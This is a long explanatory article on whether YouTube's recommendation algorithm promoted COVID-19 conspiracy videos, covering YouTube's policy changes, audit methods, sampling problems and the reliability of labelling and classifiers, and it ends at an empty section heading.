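# Whether YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Promoted COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories: The Audits and Their Limits

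## How YouTube recommended videos in the pandemic, and what "promoted" can mean

Anyone can upload videos to YouTube, Google's video-sharing site, and its recommendation algorithm picks which ones to suggest to each viewer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics accused the algorithm of steering people from ordinary coronavirus videos towards conspiracy theories about 5G phone masts, Bill Gates and vaccines. Researchers tested this with audits, in which they started from a chosen set of videos, followed the recommendations from one video to the next, and labelled what they found. The audits reached different answers about whether the algorithm drove people to conspiracy videos they would not otherwise have seen, or mostly recommended them to people who were already looking for them or had arrived from other sites. They disagree partly because "promoted" can mean at least five different things,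 and partly because YouTube kept changing its software and rules while the researchers were measuring.

### How the system picks videos

YouTube recommends videos mainly in two places, the home page and the up-next list. The home page mixes personalised suggestions with subscriptions and news. The up-next list appears beside or after the current video and depends on that video as well as on the viewer's habits. With autoplay on, the next video starts automatically, so a viewer who does nothing is still shown the video the algorithm chose. Search results differ from both because YouTube ranks them in response to the viewer's query.

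Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that recommendations lead to a large part of all viewing on the site, more than either subscriptions or search. In the site's early days, most viewing came from searches and from links people shared elsewhere.

YouTube holds billions of videos, too many to evaluate afresh for every viewer, so its recommendation system works in two stages, according to Holloway's *Recommendation Algorithms*, a guide for general readers. The first stage gathers a short list of candidate videos that might suit the viewer at that moment, and the second ranks them.

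Likeness between viewers is one source of candidates. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan: if other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz, the system may suggest jazz to someone who has never played a jazz video. The same arithmetic could link a news clip about lockdowns to a video that blames the virus on 5G. If enough people watch both, the overlap can make the 5G video a candidate for the next person who opens the news clip, without anyone at YouTube intending the connection. (Goodrow adds that the system may treat news differently, for reasons that come below.)

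YouTube ranks videos by predicting what a viewer will click, how long they will watch and whether they will be glad they watched. It added watch time in 2012, after finding that people often clicked on a misleading title and then left. Views immediately fell by 20%. Later it added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer the surveys, a machine-learning model estimates how everyone else would have answered. The ranking also uses shares, likes and dislikes.

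A one-page summary by YouTube adds the viewer's location, language and time of day to the list of inputs, alongside subscriptions and watch and search history. This matters for audits because a clean browser, with no account, cookies or viewing history, still receives an up-next list based on the current video and these details of context. That list isn't personalised, meaning YouTube hasn't adjusted it using what it knows about the viewer.

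On news, health and science, YouTube lets quality ratings override the predictions. Human evaluators, with medical doctors among the experts for health topics, rate samples of videos against public guidelines, and software trained on their ratings scores the rest of the site. On news topics, YouTube ranks videos higher if they score well for authority. It lowers the ranking of videos that the software classes as "borderline", meaning they come close to breaking YouTube's rules without doing so. For example, Goodrow said that after someone watches a video about the COVID-19 vaccine, the up-next list should offer Vox or Bloomberg and leave out misleading videos, "to the extent that our system can detect them".

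### The theories in question

The best-known theory of the pandemic's first months blamed the disease on 5G, the new generation of mobile phone networks. According to the BBC's April 2020 report on YouTube's response, *Coronavirus*, the theory's two main versions were that the signals weaken the immune system and that the virus uses the radio waves to communicate and pick its victims. People set fire to phone masts in England and Northern Ireland, although the virus was also spreading in Iran and Japan, which had not yet adopted 5G.

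Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, became a target of conspiracy theories because he was helping to pay for vaccine research. In a live YouTube interview on 6 April 2020, the British conspiracy theorist David Icke linked 5G to the pandemic, claimed that a future vaccine would contain "nanotechnology microchips" for controlling people, and said that Gates belonged in jail. The microchip story spread widely. By October, The Independent's *YouTube bans misinformation that coronavirus vaccine will kill* cited polls in which half of Fox News viewers believed that Gates had such a plan for a coronavirus vaccine.

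"Plandemic", a slickly made 26-minute interview with a discredited researcher, circulated on social media in May 2020. According to the University of Texas at Austin (2020), the video's claims included that the virus did not arise naturally, that hospitals had incentives to report COVID-19 diagnoses, that masks can cause harm and that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, was the most effective treatment.

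Only some of these claims are conspiracy theories. A conspiracy theory explains events, without adequate evidence, as the result of a powerful group's secret plot. Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whether or not it involves a plot. The hydroxychloroquine claim and the advice to take turmeric as a cure are misinformation but not conspiracy theories. The 5G theory is a conspiracy theory only if it includes a plot, for instance that someone built the masts to do harm or is hiding what they do. Icke alleged a plot, but a worried neighbour repeating that the masts make people ill might not. An audit that counts misinformation will therefore find more of it than an audit that counts conspiracy theories in the same set of videos, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

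### What the rules allowed, and when

YouTube can delete a video, or it can leave the video up and stop recommending it. It chose the second, milder measure for conspiracy videos on 25 January 2019, a day after a BuzzFeed feature on where its recommendations led, as Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*, reported for Fortune. YouTube promised to reduce recommendations of borderline content and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those selling miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The change would affect less than 1% of videos. Demoted videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to the channel's subscribers. An audit that uses a clean browser, which has no subscriptions, cannot detect those recommendations to subscribers.

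YouTube began the demotion in the United States and extended it to Britain in August 2019, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Expands New “Borderline Content”-Hunting Algorithm To The U.K* (2019). The demotion had reached every market where YouTube operates by March 2021. The company also kept adjusting it, and YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published in December 2019, reports more than 30 changes since January. Because the pandemic began during this rollout, recommendations crawled in one country in 2020 may not match those crawled in another.

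The company then changed several parts of the site within weeks. According to the log it kept for creators (YouTube, 2020), it added panels linking to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February, a shelf of COVID-19 news on the home page on 19 March and health panels in search results on 1 April. On 16 March, with fewer staff in its offices, YouTube began letting automated systems remove some videos without human review, and warned that these systems would delete some videos that broke no rule.

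Until April 2020 YouTube only demoted videos that tied the coronavirus to 5G. It changed course after the Icke interview, which about 65,000 people watched live. When the BBC asked why YouTube had permitted it, the company responded by banning all videos that blamed COVID-19 symptoms on 5G, along with anything that disputed the disease's existence or its transmission as the WHO described it. YouTube removed the interview on 7 April, according to the *London Real* decision by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, which concerned a later television programme with the same guest. Later that month the chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, extended the ban to "medically unsubstantiated" material that contradicted WHO advice, according to a second BBC report. YouTube added a page on COVID-19 misinformation to its rules on 20 May. An auditor who collected recommendations in March could therefore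 find 5G videos that an auditor in June could not, even if the algorithm had not changed.

In October 2020, before any regulator in Europe or the United States had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, YouTube also banned claims that one would kill people, make them infertile or plant microchips in them, as Culliford and Dave (2020) reported for Reuters in *YouTube bans coronavirus vaccine misinformation*. The company told reporters that it had removed over 200,000 videos with dangerous or misleading COVID-19 information since February. It was also limiting the spread of some borderline vaccine videos, but its spokesman declined to give examples, according to NDTV (2020), so outsiders could not check what it counted as borderline. In September 2021, YouTube extended the ban to false claims about all approved vaccines, including those against measles and hepatitis B (Fortune, 2021).

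YouTube later dropped most of its COVID-19 rules. It announced the end of several in 2023 and had retired the last separate ones by December 2024, according to Deseret News (2025). An earlier version of its *Medical misinformation policy* explicitly banned the claim that radiation from 5G networks causes COVID-19. The version in force in July 2026 no longer mentions that claim, though it still forbids statements about transmission that contradict local health authorities. The ban on saying that vaccines contain tracking devices is unchanged.

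The withdrawal became a political matter on 23 September 2025, when lawyers for Alphabet, Google's parent company, answered subpoenas from the US House Judiciary Committee. They wrote that Biden administration officials had "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" about pandemic videos that broke none of YouTube's rules. Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (2025) also quotes their statement that the company continued to set its policies independently. The lawyers promised an opportunity to return for creators whose channels YouTube had closed for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules that no longer applied. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports this promise alongside similar retreats by other technology companies.

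Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed the account of government pressure. In his reply, Raskin (2025) cited interviews with 20 Alphabet employees, none of whom had described coercion. Many of the answers he quotes are similar to "not that I can recall", and outreach that fell short of coercion would be consistent with both his account and the one he disputes. His argument about dates is stronger, because YouTube was removing COVID-19 videos from February 2020 and added its vaccine rules that October, both under the first Trump administration. The rules that shaped what auditors could find in 2020 thus came before the pressure that Alphabet's lawyers described.

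YouTube's reinstatement of banned creators has been more limited than "restored accounts" suggests. In October 2025 it opened a pilot that lets some banned creators request a new channel, without their old subscribers, at least a year after their ban. In a notice that autumn, the House Judiciary Committee mentioned a short window for recovering old accounts with their audiences. In August 2026 YouTube still described the pilot as gradual.

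### Five claims under one word

Icke's interview helps distinguish the things "YouTube promoted it" could mean. YouTube certainly hosted the interview, which streamed on its site for two and a half hours. Hosting a video makes a company responsible for allowing it, but doesn't involve recommending it.

A video is reachable if a viewer could have arrived at it by following recommendations. A crawl can establish this by finding a single path, but viewers may be very unlikely to follow that path. If every page offers 20 suggestions, someone who chooses among them at random will follow any given five-step path about once in 3.2 million tries (20⁵). Real viewers do not choose at random, and several paths may lead to the same video. The true odds could therefore be far better or worse, and they cannot be determined from a crawl alone.

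Exposure is how often real viewers are shown or watch a kind of video. The 65,000 people who watched Icke live all count as exposed, though some may have come through a suggestion on the home page and others through a subscription or a link on another site. Blaming the algorithm requires knowing how viewers arrived as well as how many there were.

Amplification means more exposure than some baseline would give, so a claim of amplification has no meaning until the person making it states the baseline.

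The most important claim for public health is that the recommendations changed what people believed. Several viewers of the Icke interview called in the live comments for more attacks on 5G masts, but the comments don't establish whether those viewers formed the idea during the stream or tuned in because they already held it. The Fox News figure on Gates has the same limitation. Recommendations can also change beliefs without amplification, since a video that the algorithm suggests less often than the baseline can still persuade the few people who watch it.

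### The amplification ratio

The usual way to put a number on amplification is a ratio of two shares. Let *r* be the share of conspiracy videos among the recommendations and *b* their share in the baseline. Then

*A* = *r* / *b*

and the algorithm amplifies conspiracy videos if *A* is above 1 and suppresses them if *A* is below 1.

In a hypothetical audit, 20 of 1,000 recommendations are conspiracy videos, so *r* is 2%. One analyst compares this with what people watch when they search for coronavirus videos themselves, where 0.5% are conspiracy videos. The ratio is 2 / 0.5 = 4, and the audit found 15 more conspiracy videos than the five expected at that rate. Another analyst compares the same 20 videos with everything people uploaded about the coronavirus that month, of which 5% is conspiratorial. The ratio is now 2 / 5 = 0.4, and the audit found 30 fewer than the 50 expected. The first analyst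 reports that YouTube quadrupled the presence of conspiracy theories, the second that it removed more than half of them, and both calculations are correct. The conclusion changes from promotion to reduction when the baseline rises above 2%.

Real baselines can differ this much too. Goodrow wrote that people upload far more videos claiming that the earth is flat than videos saying it is round, but the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. For a topic like that, the algorithm will look better against a baseline of uploads than against a baseline of views.

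The right baseline depends on the question. Uploads are a sensible baseline for testing whether YouTube filters the material people send it. Testing whether the algorithm steered viewers requires knowing what the same people would have watched if it had suggested nothing, or had suggested videos by some neutral rule. Nobody can observe that directly. Searches and subscriptions are imperfect substitutes, since earlier recommendations may have shaped both.

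An average also doesn't show how the videos were distributed among viewers. A share of 2% might mean that every viewer got 20 conspiracy videos in each 1,000 suggestions, or that one viewer in ten got 200 and the rest got none. Against the 0.5% baseline, the ratio for a viewer who got 200 is 40, which looks like heavy promotion. But if that viewer would have picked conspiracy videos a fifth of the time without recommendations, the right baseline is 20% and the ratio is 1.

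## Sampling the recommendation graph

Every figure for *r*, the share of recommendations that lead to conspiracy videos, comes from a sample of the recommendation graph. Each video in the graph is a point, and each recommendation is an arrow from the video a person is watching to one that YouTube suggests. Nobody outside YouTube can see the whole graph. An auditor who opens a video's page sees about 20 arrows leaving that point, and the result depends on which ones the auditor follows.

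### The steps of an audit

Auditors usually start by searching YouTube for chosen terms and keeping the top results as seed videos. They record the first *k* recommendations shown beside each seed, then open one or all of those videos and do the same there. Each move is a hop, and they stop after a fixed number *n* of hops. They repeat the procedure on other days or with other seeds. They also record the date, place and language with every list, because YouTube's recommendations vary with all three.

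Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *What's "Up Next"?*, ran this procedure daily from 7 March to 22 April 2020. They searched for "coronavirus", took the top 20 results sorted by upload date, recorded the first five suggestions beside each and followed all of them for three hops. That gives up to 100 suggestions at the first hop, 500 at the second and 2,500 at the third, or 3,100 a day. Sorting by upload date favoured channels that were then making many coronavirus videos, as the team intended. But YouTube sorts results by relevance by default, so most people who searched for "coronavirus" would have seen a different list. The team used an Australian internet address, and the suggestions included Australian channels.

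One visit to a page doesn't capture its suggestions reliably. Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020), in *Tubes and bubbles topological confinement of YouTube recommendations*, requested the suggestions beside each of their seed videos 2,000 times, about once every ten minutes for almost two weeks. Each video had a fairly stable core of 20 to 30 suggestions, beyond which the frequencies dropped steeply. Even within the core, the tenth most frequent suggestion appeared in only about 70% of requests over the first day and a half. Roth et al. therefore made 20 requests for every video in their crawls and kept only the core.

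Auditors who compare several kinds of viewer must also control this noise, because a difference between two viewers' lists might otherwise come from the hour or the city. In *It is just a flu*, Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) ran identical searches in parallel from one US location, with the same browser and operating system.

### Following every suggestion, one at random, or the first

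In a full crawl, like the Australian one, auditors follow every suggestion they record. This is the best design for mapping which videos lie near the seeds and how they link to one another. Different paths often lead to the same videos. Roth and colleagues found about 24 core suggestions per video, which would lead to some 13,000 videos at the third hop if no paths overlapped, but they reached only about 2,800. A full crawl is a poor guide to what a viewer would see, because most of the collection comes from the last hop. In the Australian crawl, 2,500 of each day's 3,100 suggestions were three clicks from the search results, so an average over the whole collection mainly describes pages that few searchers would reach.

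In a random walk, auditors pick one recommendation at random at every hop. Papadamou and colleagues searched for a term, picked one of the top 20 results, watched it, picked one of its first ten suggestions and continued for five hops. They did this 50 times for each term. The share of conspiracy videos along such paths estimates what someone who clicked at random would see. But the samples are small. Fifty walks of five hops visit at most 250 suggested videos, so each video accounts for at least 0.4 percentage points of the share.

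Auditors can run many more walks on a stored copy of the graph than on the live site. Roth and colleagues ran 100,000 on each of their stored graphs. But the recommendations in a stored graph stay fixed, while on the live site each video watched may change the next list.

A third method is to follow the first suggestion every time, which imitates a viewer who leaves autoplay on. Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2023), in *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, did this for ten hops, starting from a World Health Organization video about vaccine side effects. They ran it 40 times through YouTube's data service and 40 times in a clean browser, recording 20 suggestions at each hop. Each method produced 8,000 recommendations, but only 10% of those from the data service and 23% of those from the browser were distinct videos. A percentage based on the 8,000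 data-service recommendations may therefore be less precise than it looks, because it could depend on how the auditors labelled about 800 videos, all collected from a single starting point.

Some audits follow recommendations for fewer steps so that they can sample more widely. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, followed them for only one hop. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the recommendations shown with the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. The resulting sample of over eight million recommendations let them compare one month with the next, but they could not tell what a viewer would see after a second click. They also kept only each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, so they would probably have missed a conspiracy video that YouTube suggested beside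 only one or two channels' videos.

### Reachable and likely

With ten suggestions per video, a full crawl of five hops covers 100,000 paths. Someone clicking at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching a particular 5G video if one path ends there, and a 1 in 100 chance if 1,000 do. An auditor who reports only that the crawl reached the video omits how many paths ended there.

A viewer is much more likely to meet some conspiracy video than a particular one. If each hop has an independent 2% chance of landing on a conspiracy video, the chance of meeting at least one in five hops is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Over 20 hops it is about 33%. So "2% of recommendations" and "a third of viewers" could both describe the same graph, depending on how long people keep clicking.

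Rarer videos can be reachable even when a viewer is very unlikely to encounter them. If each hop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on a conspiracy video, a full crawl of five hops, which collects up to 111,110 suggestions, should include about 11. The auditor could truthfully write that YouTube's recommendations lead from a news clip to 11 conspiracy videos within five clicks, but only about one in 2,000 random walkers would encounter any of them.

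According to *Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, one crawler reached conspiracy videos from starting points as innocent as martial arts and tiny houses, but this doesn't show how likely viewers are to reach them. What an audit can reach also depends on which types of recommendation it includes. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) collected recommendations of channels as well as videos. It could reach videos of the alt-right, a loose part of the white supremacist movement, from milder political channels only through the channel recommendations.

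### Why real clicks behave differently

The 9.6% figure assumes the hops are independent, but conspiracy videos tend to lead to other conspiracy videos. Suppose ordinary videos lead to a conspiracy video 1% of the time, and conspiracy videos lead to other conspiracy videos 50% of the time. In the long run, about 2% of hops still land on a conspiracy video. A random walker who starts from an ordinary video has a 4.9% chance of reaching a conspiracy video within five hops, and one who starts from a conspiracy video has a 52% chance of reaching another.

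Viewers also choose videos by their titles and thumbnails, give most attention to the top of the list, and can stop watching or type in a new search. If each page again has ten suggestions, each with an independent 2% chance of being a conspiracy video, a viewer who clicks on one whenever it appears has about a 64% chance of watching at least one within five hops (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), while a viewer who always avoids them will almost certainly watch none. Both viewers get recommendations with the same rate of conspiracy videos, but neither has the random walker's 9.6% chance of watching one.

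Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to test how the way users choose items affects measured amplification. They created 600 artificial users, 600 items on five political topics from far left to far right, and a recommender that suggested what similar users had chosen. When users who started with one far-right item clicked at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. In a second run, users chose according to their tastes, and on average they picked extreme items less often than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender. An auditor using random walks could therefore report that a recommender amplifies extreme items even if it reduces how often people with settled tastes choose them.

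Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West compare the simulation to an existence proof, which shows that such a result is possible, but YouTube's real system is far more complicated. The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The first is that extreme items appeal only to a small niche, but half of Fox News viewers in the 2020 polls believed the story about Bill Gates and microchips. The second is that tastes stay fixed, but critics of YouTube say that its recommendations change them.

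### What the seeds decide

What an audit can show depends on the search it starts from. Someone who searches for "coronavirus" may want case numbers or travel rules, so recommendations that lead from there to a conspiracy video support the charge that YouTube steered ordinary viewers. An audit that starts from "vaccine microchip" tests what YouTube offers people who have already heard the theory and are curious about it or believe it. Such an audit could find a high share of conspiracy videos even if searches for "coronavirus" led to almost none, and a clean result for "coronavirus" would not show what believers were getting.

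A loaded search term can still return harmless seed videos. In *"Down the Rabbit Hole" of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube*, Tang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2021) built four networks in November 2019, just before the pandemic, by following the first six related videos for three levels. Two networks started from search phrases and two from videos that the team took from playlists. The table shows their findings for the videos about vaccines.

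| Starting point | Videos about vaccines | Anti-vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine phrases, such as "vaccine saves lives" | 41 | 3 (7%) |
| Anti-vaccine phrases, such as "vaccine kills" | 40 | 5 (12.5%) |
| 16 vaccine conspiracy videos | 70 | 36 (51%) |
| 8 videos of anti-vaccine "experts" | 40 | 25 (63%) |

Changing the search phrases made little difference, apparently because YouTube was already ranking reliable sources highly in its search results, but starting from the videos themselves made a very large difference. The second result fits the case of a viewer who follows a link from another site and is then recommended similar videos. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the anti-vaccine totals may include some of the seed videos and different people labelled the search and playlist networks.

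Drawing seeds at random from all of YouTube would avoid the choice of a topic, but most of the seeds would be videos that almost nobody watches. When Roth and colleagues drew 50 random videos, the median one had 115 views. Starting from popular news channels, as Faddoul and colleagues did, measures what YouTube suggests beside news but leaves out music, games and wellness videos, where people might also come across the theories.

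### Seeds that disappear from search

Many auditors collect their seeds through YouTube's search API, which lets a program send a query and receive a list of videos. For *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina sent the same 11 queries to the API every week for six months from April 2024. The queries included "Ukraine war", "Obesity" and "Mukbang", a genre of videos in which people eat in front of the camera. For each query, they searched one publication day at a time to get around the limit of 500 results per search.

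For "Ukraine war" and "Mukbang", the searches returned about 450 videos a day for the most recent 20 days, about 130 a day for the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer a day for anything older. Most of the missing videos were still on YouTube. A search for the June 2024 European Parliament election on the day after voting ended returned 8,354 videos from the preceding month. The same search returned 3,035 five weeks later and 635 after ten weeks, a loss of 92%. Even among the ten most viewed videos in the first search, five were missing from the later ones, though all ten were still online.

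Search results also changed when the age of the videos was not a factor. One search for "Mukbang" returned 2,407 videos from a single week. A week later, the same search returned 775 of those and 1,510 others from the same period. Many results were also off topic. Under the default ranking, only 17% of the videos returned for "European Parliament election" had matching words in their title, description or tags. Auditors who use such results as seeds without checking them may therefore start from unrelated videos.

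Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, found the same instability with older topics. He ran identical searches for six past events or subjects 16 times over 12 weeks. For most topics, the overlap between the first and last sets of results (videos in both sets divided by videos in either) fell to as little as 0.3, so fewer than half of each set's videos were in the other. Deletions cannot explain this, because later searches also returned videos that earlier ones had missed. The Higgs boson, by far the smallest topic, gave the steadiest results, so a narrow term may give more repeatable seeds than a huge one like "coronavirus".

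Both teams measured the interface years after the main pandemic audits, so nobody knows whether it lost videos at the same rate in 2020. If it did, this would have mattered little to researchers who needed only what YouTube was offering on the day of their search. But researchers who searched in December 2020 for videos from March, perhaps to estimate the baseline share of conspiracy videos among uploads, would have found only a small fraction of them. Their estimate would still be right if conspiracy videos and other videos dropped out at the same rate, but they could not have checked this from the search results alone.

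### Where the suggestions come from

Once they had seeds, auditors could get suggestions from three main sources. The easiest was the related-videos API, a setting called *relatedToVideoId* in the same search service. A program sent the identifier of one video and received a list of others. According to the documentation of *get_related_videos*, an R function for using the API, the default was up to 50 videos, with details such as title, channel, description and publication date. The API supplied no viewing figures for the suggestions, so auditors couldn't tell how often YouTube had shown one to a real viewer.

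The API's list also differed from the one beside a video on the site. Papadamou and colleagues explain that the API selected videos by their similarity to the current one and by general viewer engagement, without personalisation. For this reason, Ng and colleagues distinguish "related" from "recommended" videos. A program also could not use the API to watch a video or load the home page, so it could not build a viewing history.

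The second source, a clean browser, gives auditors the up-next list itself, but it takes more work because a program has to load each page and extract the suggestions. The third, a logged-in account, is the only one that includes a long viewing history, and it takes the most work. Papadamou and colleagues registered three accounts with the same age and gender, verified them by phone, and had each one watch 100 videos. After every run, they deleted whatever the account had done since those 100 videos, so that one experiment would not affect the next. They found that a watch history changed the results, while the API and the clean browser gave similar ones.

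Google announced on 12 June 2023 that it would withdraw *relatedToVideoId*, and ended support on 7 August. Its notice to programmers gave no reason. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the large number of YouTube audits mainly to the access the company's API once gave. Since the withdrawal, researchers have had to collect recommendations in other ways. *MythTriage* (2025), a study of myths about opioid addiction, used another Google interface, InnerTube, to collect the top four recommendations beside each of 1,776 videos.

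Nobody can now repeat the pandemic crawls, partly because YouTube withdrew the old API. Even with that API, an auditor would get only current recommendations between the videos that remain, because YouTube offers no archive of past ones. The lists that researchers saved in 2020 are the only record outside YouTube of what it recommended then.

### Videos deleted before collection

Someone who kept a video's identifier can still reach it after it drops out of search, but not after it is deleted. Journalists who follow First Draft's *Misinformation networks on YouTube*, a how-to guide to crawling, remove deleted videos from their list of seeds before they start, because a deleted video has no suggestions to collect. This step is unavoidable, but it excludes the videos that YouTube judged worst and every path that ran through them.

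The effect of deleted videos on an audit depends on when it collected its data and which period it describes. YouTube removed the Icke interview within a day or so, so a daily crawl that spring had only a brief chance of recording a recommendation to it. The crawl by Papadamou and colleagues, who collected their first set of videos in August, had none. Earlier deletions cause no error in an estimate of what YouTube recommended in August, since viewers then couldn't see those videos either. But an August crawl will underestimate how often YouTube had recommended conspiracy videos since the start of the pandemic.

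Deletions can also distort a trend. Faddoul and colleagues began with 1,146 seed channels and ended with 1,080, after some of the channels closed or stopped posting. If the lost channels had led to more conspiracy videos than the others, part of any decline the team measured would come from losing those seeds, not from a change in the algorithm.

Auditors also lose videos between recording a recommendation and labelling it. They can reduce this loss by saving each video's title, description and transcript immediately, and they can report how much the remaining gaps could change the result. Suppose an audit collects 1,000 recommendations, but 30 of the videos are gone when labelling starts, and 15 of the other 970 are conspiracy videos. The true share is 1.5% if none of the missing videos was conspiratorial and 4.5% if all of them were. An auditor who drops the 30 will report about 1.5%, the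 bottom of that range. The 4.5% figure is unlikely too, because the automated systems that YouTube relied on in spring 2020 also deleted videos that broke no rule.

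## Labelling the videos and finding clusters

After saving a list of recommendations, auditors must decide which videos are conspiracy videos. They write a codebook, which defines each category and usually gives examples, and ask people to apply it to a sample of the videos. Most teams then train a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled sample, and use it on the rest, because few can pay people to watch tens of thousands of videos. The share of conspiracy videos they report depends on the wording of the codebook and on the mistakes of both the people and the program.

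### How the definition changes the count

Faddoul and colleagues classed a video as conspiratorial if its main thesis largely met four criteria: it explained events as secret plots by powerful forces, contradicted the scientific consensus, relied on supposed inside information instead of evidence, and could not be disproved. Papadamou and colleagues used a similar list to define pseudoscience, but a video had to meet only one of their criteria. Their examples of pseudoscience include the 5G theory, astrology and meditation.

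Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024), in *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, audited YouTube's search results in the United States and South Africa for COVID-19 misinformation. They based their codebook on Google's rules and the advice of health authorities in both countries, and also counted xenophobic names such as "China virus". Videos about the virus's origin in Wuhan got a separate label, because a declassified US intelligence report had judged both a laboratory leak and a natural origin plausible. These videos counted as misinformation only if they repeated a claim the report rejected, such as that the virus was a biological weapon.

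Ng and colleagues' label "anti-vaccine or hesitancy" covers videos that call the vaccines dangerous, but also videos that oppose vaccine mandates or support "vaccine choice", even if everything in them is true.

The table applies these four definitions to five invented videos.

| Message of the video | Conspiracy | Pseudoscience | Misinformation | Anti-vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates is hiding microchips in the vaccine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
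| Governments are hiding that 5G causes COVID-19 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Turmeric cures COVID-19 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Vaccine mandates violate personal freedom | no | no | no | yes |
| Guided meditation for beginners | no | yes | no | no |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

An auditor could report a figure from 40% to 80% for the same five videos, depending on the labels used. The conspiracy and anti-vaccine labels apply to the same number of videos, but only the Gates video has both.

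Labellers also have to separate a video's subject from its position. A doctor who explains why phone masts don't spread viruses uses much the same words as someone who believes they do. Of the top-ten search results that Jung and colleagues collected, about 32% supported COVID-19 misinformation and 36% opposed it. Labelling by subject alone would have put both groups, roughly two-thirds of the results, in one category.

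### Measuring agreement

People who apply the same codebook often disagree, and some of their agreement is luck. Suppose that 57% of all labels are "irrelevant", 22% "pseudoscience" and 21% "science". Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 42% of videos (0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21²). Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of labellers does better than that:

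κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, the share of all pairs of labels for the same video that match, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If half the pairs match, kappa is (0.50 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.14. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers conventionally call values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

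Papadamou and colleagues hired 992 people through Appen, a crowdsourcing company, to label about 6,650 videos. They collected three labels for each video and paid $0.03 per label. Before starting, each worker had to label at least three of five test videos correctly. This was a weak filter, since someone guessing among the three possible labels would pass about 21% of the time. The final labels had a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.14.

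The team then dropped the 915 videos (13.8%) on which all three workers chose different labels, and kappa rose to 0.24. The increase came from removing the videos with no agreement, not from the workers becoming more reliable. Dropping these videos also removed borderline cases that would still come up in the audit. Each remaining video got the label that most of its workers had chosen. The team also merged "science" and "irrelevant" into "other", which left 1,325 pseudoscience videos and 4,409 others.

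These labels are more accurate than a kappa of 0.24 suggests, because a majority of three workers makes fewer mistakes than one worker. If each worker picked the right label 62% of the time and split the errors evenly between the two wrong ones, all three would choose different labels for about 13% of videos, close to the share the team dropped. The majority would be right on about 78% of the rest, or about 87% if confusing "science" with "irrelevant" didn't count as an error. When the first author relabelled 600 videos as a check, the workers' labels did slightly better than this estimate, with a precision of 0.92 (the share of flagged videos that belong in the category) and a recall of 0.91 (the share of videos in the category that get flagged).

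### Two classifiers

Papadamou and colleagues trained their classifier on each video's title, description, tags, transcript and up to 200 comments. It matched the workers' label on 79% of videos. But a program that always answered "other" would have matched on 77%, since 4,409 of the 5,734 videos were in that category.

The published recall is 0.79, the same as the accuracy. The team seems to have averaged recall over all the categories in proportion to their size, which always makes it equal to accuracy, so the figure does not mean that the classifier flagged 79% of the pseudoscience videos. The precision is 0.77, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.74. A classifier that flagged only 18% of the pseudoscience videos and 2.5% of the others would produce all four figures. One that flagged half of the pseudoscience videos could not have the same accuracy and such a low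 F1 score.

An author later watched every video that the classifier flagged during the experiments, which removed the false alarms but not the misses. The team therefore describes its results as a lower bound, and the true figures may be well above it. If the classifier also missed 82% of the pseudoscience in the experiments, a reported share of 1% would mean a true share of 5% to 6%. Some of the apparent misses may be the workers' mistakes, which would make the gap smaller. The comparisons between simulated viewers are more reliable than the shares, because the ratio between viewers doesn't change if the classifier misses the same fraction for each.

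Ng and colleagues collected 500 videos by searching for vaccine terms such as "vaccine kills", and had four workers label each one. They kept the 377 videos (75%) on which at least three of the four agreed, of which 76 were anti-vaccine. Like dropping the disputed videos, this left them with easier cases than an audit would include. Their best classifier had an accuracy of 0.72, against 0.46 for always answering "pro-vaccine", the largest category. It scored lower than the pseudoscience classifier but improved far more on always guessing the largest category.

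But their estimate of the classifier's accuracy is rough, because they set aside only 37 videos for testing, which would include seven or eight anti-vaccine ones if the mix was typical. The accuracy score of 0.72 is probably an average of several runs, since no whole number of correct answers out of 37 gives that figure. For anti-vaccine videos, the classifier had a recall of 0.79 and an F1 score of 0.70, which together imply a precision of about 0.63.

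### An "irrelevant" video about excess deaths

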